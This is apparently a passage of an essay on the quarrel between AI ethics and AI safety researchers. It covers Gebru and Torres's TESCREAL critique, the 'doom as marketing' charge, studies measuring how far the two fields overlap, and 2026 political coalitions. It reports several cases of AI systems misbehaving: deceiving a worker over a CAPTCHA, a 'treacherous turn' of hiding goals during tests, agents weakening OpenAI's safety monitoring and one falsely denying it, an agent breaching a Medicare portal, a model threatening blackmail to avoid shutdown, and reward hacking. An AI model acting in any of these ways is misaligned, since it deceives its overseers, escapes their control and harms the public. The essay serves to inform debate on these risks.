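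Another version of Gebru's objection, published in Tech Policy Press, is that predictions of extinction are unfalsifiable because nobody can disprove something that has not happened yet. That is true of extinction itself, but researchers can test the steps towards it. During safety tests in 2023, for example, GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. If much more capable systems never deceived anybody or evaded oversight, the argument for extinction risk would be weaker. The danger is speculative because nobody has observed a takeover, but that does not mean it is unsupported.

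### A system that nobody can test

Gebru also drew a better argument from the engineering background behind "Datasheets for Datasets". She told The Markup that circuit designers learn about ideal components that always work perfectly, and then discover that real ones do not. A component's data sheet might give its operating temperature range, and an engineer can test the component at both ends.

Gebru and Torres (2024) apply this reasoning to AGI in *The TESCREAL bundle*, a paper in the journal First Monday. Engineers can test a system with a specific application because they know what it is for. AGI is supposed to do nearly everything, so nobody can list the conditions in which it has to work or say what would count as a failure. On this view, "safe AGI" is a contradiction in engineering terms. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, like the products tested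 in "Gender Shades", which was possible because each product had a single task.

One reply is that people already rely on computer operating systems and newly qualified doctors, even though both are general-purpose and neither has been tested in every situation. Testers can also look for a particular danger, such as help with making weapons, without knowing everything a model will be used for. But such tests cannot show that no dangers remain.

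Many people in AI safety would go further than Gebru here. Häggström describes the fear of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine hides its goals or abilities until it is strong enough to act on them. If an AI system, unlike a capacitor, can recognise a test and behave well because of it, passing the test proves little. The signatories of the pause letter wanted labs to show that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that is very hard to meet if Gebru and Torres are right.

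The argument therefore supports people who want to stop the race to AGI, including many who fear extinction. It is also hard to reconcile with her dismissal of their fears. If AGI is unsafe by design, there is reason to worry when a company spends billions of dollars building it. Gebru avoids this conclusion by doubting that the companies will build AGI. In her view, what they release will be dangerous for more ordinary reasons, such as poor testing. In June 2026 she told Scientific American that her field was "corporate-driven and sloppy", and that it neglected basic practices such as keeping test data separate from training data.

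### The TESCREAL thesis

The rest of the First Monday paper asks why so many people want to build AGI in the first place. Gebru and Torres blame a group of overlapping movements, for which they invented the acronym TESCREAL:

- **Transhumanism**, whose supporters want technology to transform human bodies and minds.
- **Extropianism**, the first organised transhumanist movement, which grew up around 1990.
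- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation that a machine able to improve itself will race past human intelligence.
- **Cosmism**, which in its modern form looks forward to colonising space and re-engineering the universe.
- **Rationalism**, a movement of people who try to reason better.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism**.

Torres, once a longtermist, said in the Truthdig conversation that the acronym began as a way to save space, because Torres and Gebru kept having to explain that someone like the philosopher Nick Bostrom was connected to nearly all of these movements.

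Gebru and Torres begin their historical argument with eugenics. Early twentieth-century eugenicists tried to change the population by controlling who had children. Some also imagined going beyond humanity, and this became transhumanism. Later transhumanists placed their hopes in genetic engineering and AI. Gebru said she had expected a subtle link to AGI and was surprised by how direct it was. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI and co-edited an early book on it, also wrote a cosmist manifesto. By her account, he wanted AGI to bring about beings that were no longer human. Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices about race, class and disability survive in these circles and influence which systems people build and whom those systems harm.

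The historical link to eugenics is strongest for transhumanism. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word, was president of the British Eugenics Society. The connection to rationalism and effective altruism depends more on shared members, donors and conferences. This account does not explain Hinton's and Bengio's worry about AI very well, and Gebru says that neither belonged to the bundle. She attributes Bengio's change of mind to conversations with Tegmark, and notes that Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. This may explain how the two came to worry, but it does not show that the worry is mistaken.

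The thesis as a whole has the same problem, because an idea can have ugly origins and still be correct. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers who study racial bias routinely use. An idea's origins do give a reason to check whether the old values still influence it. Torres says several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, known for his writing on race and intelligence. That is a fair criticism of those people, but Häggström's three premises don't include the claim that some groups of people are worth more than others, so rejecting Murray doesn't affect the premises. In a footnote to the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute gave eugenics as an example of a technology that society had rightly halted.

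Häggström dismisses much of the paper as "grievance archaeology". He also accuses Gebru and Torres of omitting the last 14 words when they quote Hinton's comparison of the two threats. If so, the omission makes Hinton seem indifferent to harms he called urgent.

Torres argues that the people who want to slow AI down and those who want to speed it up share a vision of a technological utopia, and disagree mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everybody. On this view, the cautious ones would join the race if they ever decided that the problem was solved. Häggström had thought this absurd, but he came to see some signs of it in the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed the extinction statement and raced ahead anyway.

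Häggström suggests that ethicists who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. He admits that this is speculation. It has the same weakness as the TESCREAL thesis, because it explains why people might hold a view without showing that the view is wrong.

### Doom as marketing

The charge of self-interest, which is easier to check, is that saying a product could end the world helps the companies behind it in two ways. It makes the product sound immensely powerful, and so worth buying or investing in. It also gives the companies a say when governments write the rules, which can lead to regulatory capture (rules shaped to suit the companies). Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big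 Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

Sam Altman's behaviour in 2023 fits the charge. Tech Policy Press pointed out that he signed the extinction statement soon after suggesting that the European Union's planned AI law might force OpenAI to leave Europe. The law would have imposed duties on his company, which the statement's general warning did not. But the theory does not account for Bengio, who is a university professor, or Hinton, who gave up his job at Google. The arguments about superintelligence also existed for years before these companies had anything to sell.

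Gebru criticized AI company leaders again in October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award for her work on the harms of AI. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, quotes her as saying that Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei market "faulty, unreliable systems" as "superintelligent". She said they were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid being held liable under existing laws. Two days before the interview, Musk, Amodei and other technology executives had joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards for AI, an arrangement close to the self-regulation she described.

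Gebru went further in her November interview with Duran. She thought OpenAI and Anthropic had been "amping up this rhetoric" because they were planning to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to sell shares. Both could be true at different times. But if warnings of doom count as marketing whether or not a company goes public, it is hard to see how a company could disprove the charge. Critics also fault predictions of extinction for being hard to disprove.

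Late that month Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Although this is not self-regulation, it could still favour Anthropic, since a large company can afford testing that might ruin a small one. However, a power to block training would affect the largest labs first.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Gebru uses the same phrase from a very different political position. Sacks favours light regulation and fears that strict rules would protect the leading companies from competitors, while Gebru wants the law to hold those companies responsible for the harm they do. Deciding which rules to adopt requires examining whom each one would burden, since the shared phrase doesn't settle the question.

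### The evidence of 2026

Gebru's description of AI as faulty and unreliable is now harder to accept without qualification. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's AI found its own refutation. These results support Häggström's premises about what machines can do and how soon, but they are not evidence of what a machine's goals would be.

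An AI system can prove hard theorems and still be unreliable elsewhere. Mathematicians can run a proof through a program that rejects any faulty step, but no such program checks what an AI agent does on the internet, where the record is worse. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). A few days later it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence at a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

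The most serious case for the public was in Australia. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) describes how in June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

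People in AI safety can see these cases as small versions of what they predicted. The agents did things nobody had asked for, in the monitoring cases they reduced human oversight, and one gave a false account afterwards. None of this required hatred of people, and a more capable agent could do far more damage by the same means.

Gebru's argument about testing leads to a different reading, in which OpenAI gave general-purpose software access to the internet without knowing what it would do, and a public health service bore the consequences. Calling the agent "rogue" shifts attention away from the company that released it. On this reading, the three-month silence is as bad as the breach, and the remedy is to hold OpenAI liable, as a court might hold any other firm whose product broke into a government system.

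The two readings differ most in what they imply about future cases. If these were ordinary software faults, better testing and narrower permissions should make them rarer even as the models improve, but if they come from how capable agents pursue goals, those measures will help less as the agents get better at working around them. There are too few published cases, and OpenAI's explanation is too uncertain, to decide between the two.

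Some people already combine them. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies over their use of copyrighted work, has as little patience as Gebru with science-fiction scenarios. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) complains that they are mainly "a vessel for fear" and do not help anybody write better policy. But he said that one part of a scenario in a newspaper article, AI systems hacking their way out of containment, was plausible and already happening.

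## Whether the split is real, and attempts to mend it

Butterick fits neither camp neatly, and some scholars think the camps are largely a stereotype. Others attribute the dispute to different timescales, or deny that there was ever a single field to split.

### Timescales, schisms and stereotypes

In January 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that dividing near-term from long-term concerns about AI was a mistake, because the two are connected. For example, rules that make a company answer for a biased hiring program could also help when it releases a more powerful system.

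In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that the two camps could cooperate through what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want outside auditors to check a model for discrimination, while a safety researcher wants them to check it for dangerous abilities. Both can ask for the audit without first persuading each other. In 2023 Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher urged people to separate the question of how large a risk is from the politics of talking about it. They warned that society might otherwise manage neither kind of risk.

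Timescale explains less of the quarrel than this hopeful work suggests. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that uncontrolled AI could do serious harm within a decade. If the two sides differed only about dates, their quarrel should have eased as AI advanced, but it grew much louder in 2023. Gebru says that the machines people fear are imaginary rather than far off, and that talking about them helps the companies.

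Emily Bender, Gebru's co-author on "Stochastic Parrots", objected to the idea of a split for a different reason. In her July 2023 essay "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", she argued that the people who feared all-powerful AI and the people who documented its actual harms had never been one group that could split.

Bender is right about the history. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) begins its account of AI safety with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and with Yudkowsky. It says AI safety entered mainstream computer science through a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, which turned abstract fears into engineering problems such as "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without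 doing the job. But movements with separate origins can still work together, as churches and trade unions often do, so this history is a better argument against the word than against cooperation.

Gebru does not seem to have objected to the word "schism" herself. Her TESCREAL thesis also supports the idea of a split, since it traces the safety movement to intellectual origins that her own field does not share.

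Bristow and colleagues accept that the two communities have different roots but think that "two camps" is a caricature. Using articles, blogs and social media posts rather than a survey, they described the stereotype of each side and listed where it breaks down. People disagree about whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous and whether recent progress is a real leap, and a person's view on one of these questions does not determine their view on the others. The usual picture also leaves out security specialists, people in poorer countries and "accelerationists", who want AI to develop faster. Both the political left and right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not.

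They do think some differences are real. The main one is over how likely AI is to escape control. They also associate safety research with the utilitarian aim of protecting the greatest number, and ethics research with putting the worst-off first. They worry that people who keep hearing about two camps will sort themselves into them. One remedy they suggest is for more people to become "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other side.

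Bristow and colleagues also reply to the TESCREAL thesis, using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. Nearly everyone accepts the concept of safe AI. A conception is one detailed version of it, such as the belief that humanity's future depends on building AGI safely. Critics can reject that conception while still accepting the concept. Gebru's proposal, to build systems for defined tasks and test them properly, is another conception of safety.

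### Counting papers and co-authors

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared what the two fields write about. The 1,770 ethics papers were the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier review (383) and from 35 organisations and some individual researchers (1,397).

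They first used software to find words and topics that tend to occur together, which helped them list risks and remedies for each field, including 60 risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of the two then read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three labels, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. They treated a safety paper with an ethics label, or the reverse, as a sign of overlap.

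The two fields overlapped a good deal. Both studied models that nobody can interpret, misleading benchmarks, weak regulation, undisclosed training data and malicious use. Ethics researchers were almost alone in studying software that manages workers, data collected without consent, and the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision, as safety researchers were in studying agents that collude or improve themselves. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in their work, which safety researchers almost never did.

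Ethics and safety researchers can study the same topic for different purposes. Ethics researchers want explanations of a model's decisions so that people can hold someone accountable after it fails, for instance when it wrongly refuses them a loan. Safety researchers want to understand the model well enough to prevent the failure.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a program to turn each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If each list is treated as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. The average cosine between ethics and safety papers from the same year has risen over time, mostly because safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper. The fields may be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be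 making scientific prose more uniform. Both fields also now write about chatbots, which would give them a shared vocabulary even if they disagreed.

Titles and abstracts show what researchers chose to advertise, but not how deeply a paper engages with a subject. The labels also depend on one person's judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research, and so removed some of the work most likely to join the fields. They also left out blogs, where much of the hostility appears.

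Roytburg and Miller studied who works with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and passed a check by a language model. They called a paper "pure" if its keywords all came from one field. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of the links, 83.1% joined people in the same field. The figures for each field alone are lower, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a link between the fields counts once in the overall figure but against both fields separately. They also measured how many pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected through a chain of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% were connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were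 shuffled at random. The separation is real, though on this measure it is moderate.

Their claim that the connection between the fields is unusually fragile has weaker support. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics, but the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few people seems to be normal in such networks. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the top 1%'s share to zero with both the real and the shuffled labels. Just over half of the 4,564 authors also matched keywords from both fields. One paper was enough for that, so these authors need not belong to both communities, but they do not look confined to one field either.

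The findings of overlapping topics and separate social circles are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Two researchers can study the same flaw in the same model, publish at different conferences, work for different employers and never meet. Their abstracts will look alike, but the co-author network will show no link between them. Shared topics make cooperation possible, but researchers still need a reason to cooperate, and those in each field may keep rediscovering what people in the other already know.

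In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to sort a larger set of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025 and overtook ethics papers, which numbered 1,213 that year. About two-thirds of ethics papers appeared at the general AI conferences where nearly all safety papers appeared, but only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. The two fields also relied on different evidence.

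| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Include audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions of the fields widen the last gap, because they usually counted papers on social bias in language models as ethics. To get around this, they also checked the vocabulary of papers in both fields. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Several of the others found that filters for toxic language, or the training meant to make models behave well, harmed speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of safety measures, but the researchers published their findings as ethics research, where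 the people who build the filters may never see them.

Silva and Oduro accept Gebru and Torres's account of the safety movement's origins, and conclude that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on whose harm is at stake. Their own figures complicate that conclusion, because only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about scheming AI, dangerous abilities, biological weapons or ways of controlling untrustworthy systems. Most were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Work on catastrophe often appears in preprints and blogs, but the typical conference paper on safety is not about human extinction.

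### Attempts at cooperation

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, gave a talk to effective altruists at the University of Texas. He discussed the hostility between AI ethics and alignment, and described a project clearly useful to both, a hidden watermark in text written by a language model. The model would choose among likely next words by a secret rule, which readers would not notice but anyone with the key could detect. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had a working tool for about a year and had not released it. The exchange over the pause letter had already shown that the two sides agreed about watermarks, but they had no way to make a company act.

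The Center for AI Safety tried endorsing policies from the ethics side. In June 2023, shortly after its one-sentence statement on extinction, it published a short document supporting measures against both present and future harms. The measures included legal liability for damage that AI causes, closer scrutiny of general-purpose systems and human oversight of automated decisions. Some came from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of technology companies. The document received far less attention than the extinction statement.

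A month later, in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued for redefining safety research. They noted that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and they called the field's technical agenda inadequate. Their article helped start the sociotechnical approach, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out and say still lacks a clear meaning in practice.

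Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru, has come closest to the safety camp's concerns from the ethics side. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), she and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face ranked agents by how much control people hand over to them. They argued that the risks to people grow with each level, and opposed developing agents at the highest level, which can write and run their own code without human constraints. Their argument does not depend on superintelligence or a theory about what machines want, so someone who shares all of Gebru's doubts could accept it. Many people in AI safety want the same limit because they fear losing control, but companies have kept giving agents more freedom.

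The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has tried to bring the two fields together. Led by Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, it held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Roytburg and Miller praise the association but note that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics into separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this kind of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence", in which people share a venue but talk past one another. It avoids conflict, but problems that involve both fields can be neglected.

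Roytburg and Miller would prefer tests that require researchers to address both ethics and safety. One example is a benchmark in which a model must resist attempts to make it misbehave and also treat different groups fairly. That could catch a filter that blocks abuse but also silences speakers of African American English. They also suggest that auditors looking for bias use the techniques safety researchers developed for examining the inside of a model.

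### The Sanders panel and the campaigns of 2026

The most prominent attempt to bring the left into the safety camp was a panel held by Bernie Sanders, a senator known for defending workers. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes the 75-minute discussion, streamed from the Capitol on 29 April. Sanders invited Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher David Krueger, and two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. He wrote in the announcement, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, that the people building AI "admit they may not be able to control it".

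Five days later Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, devoted an episode of their podcast to criticising the panel, with policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal as their guest. In Bender and Hanna (2026), *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned labour and data centres only in asides before returning to doom. Maréchal objected to the comparison with nuclear weapons. She said everyone understands that people decide whether to build and use a bomb, whereas the panel treated AI itself as the danger and left out the people who build and profit from it.

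Some of their objections are stronger than others. Bender doubted that a treaty like those on nuclear weapons could work, because governments would be making promises about private companies. But governments already do this under the Montreal Protocol, which bound them to phase out chemicals that private firms made. Hanna dismissed Krueger's claim that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code and trying to automate research. She asked for his evidence and doubted that scores on coding tests reflect real work. Her doubt about the tests is reasonable, but AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis later that year, so the attempt to automate research no longer looks far-fetched.

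Tegmark had also described an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Bender replied that the system had merely produced interactive fiction. The scenario was staged, but a model that produced the same text while connected to a real email account could do damage, whether or not it had anything resembling a motive.

Their argument about alliances was mainly about money and power. Maréchal said that progressives were wrongly treating effective altruists as allies because both opposed the technology industry's right wing. She added that effective altruists were also putting money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. She did not object to Sanders working on AI, and praised an event a few weeks earlier at which he and union leaders had discussed how employers could use it to impoverish workers. Bender and Hanna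 have long seen AI enthusiasts and doomsayers as what KQED, a Californian broadcaster, called "flip sides of the same coin", because both assume that the technology is immensely powerful.

Tegmark has built a coalition that he jokingly calls "Bernie to Bannon". In March, Hardin (2026) announced the Future of Life Institute's statement of principles in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. Religious groups, conservative media figures, unions and progressive organisations supported the statement. In September, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, were on the programme of the same Washington conference on limits for AI (CBS News, *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*). Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI", modelled on the American agency that approves medicines (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie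 Sanders, Steve Bannon*). AI Now had examined the same model in 2024.

Some groups that study AI's present harms have worked with safety groups. The research institute Data & Society, where Oduro works, signed a letter published by the Economic Policy Institute that urged Congress to protect workers and communities. So did the Future of Life Institute, the youth-led safety group Encode AI, and the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions. Neither DAIR nor the AI Now Institute signed it. AI Now gathered a separate coalition of civil rights, labour and environmental groups, which the Future of Life Institute did not join. At least one organisation, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, signed both the letter and the coalition's statement.

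### What Gebru accepts

Gebru took no part in the podcast episode, and Hanna does not necessarily speak for her. Gebru agrees with the safety camp on some policies. In 2023 she and her co-authors endorsed several of the pause letter's recommendations, and she has long wanted outside oversight and legal liability, which many safety advocates also support. But she refuses to treat the fear of superintelligence as a shared starting point.

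Her main reason is close to Maréchal's. In May 2023 she told the Guardian that such talk "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool", which lets those people avoid responsibility. Her other reasons are that she sees no evidence for the danger and distrusts the movement's money and its ideas about who matters.

This leaves room for the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas proposed, as long as a rule serves both purposes. Liability serves both, because a court can apply it to a biased hiring program as well as to an agent that breaks into a government system. A law that covers only models trained with enormous computing power makes sense to someone who thinks the most capable systems are the most dangerous, but it would leave out all three products that Gebru and Buolamwini tested in "Gender Shades".
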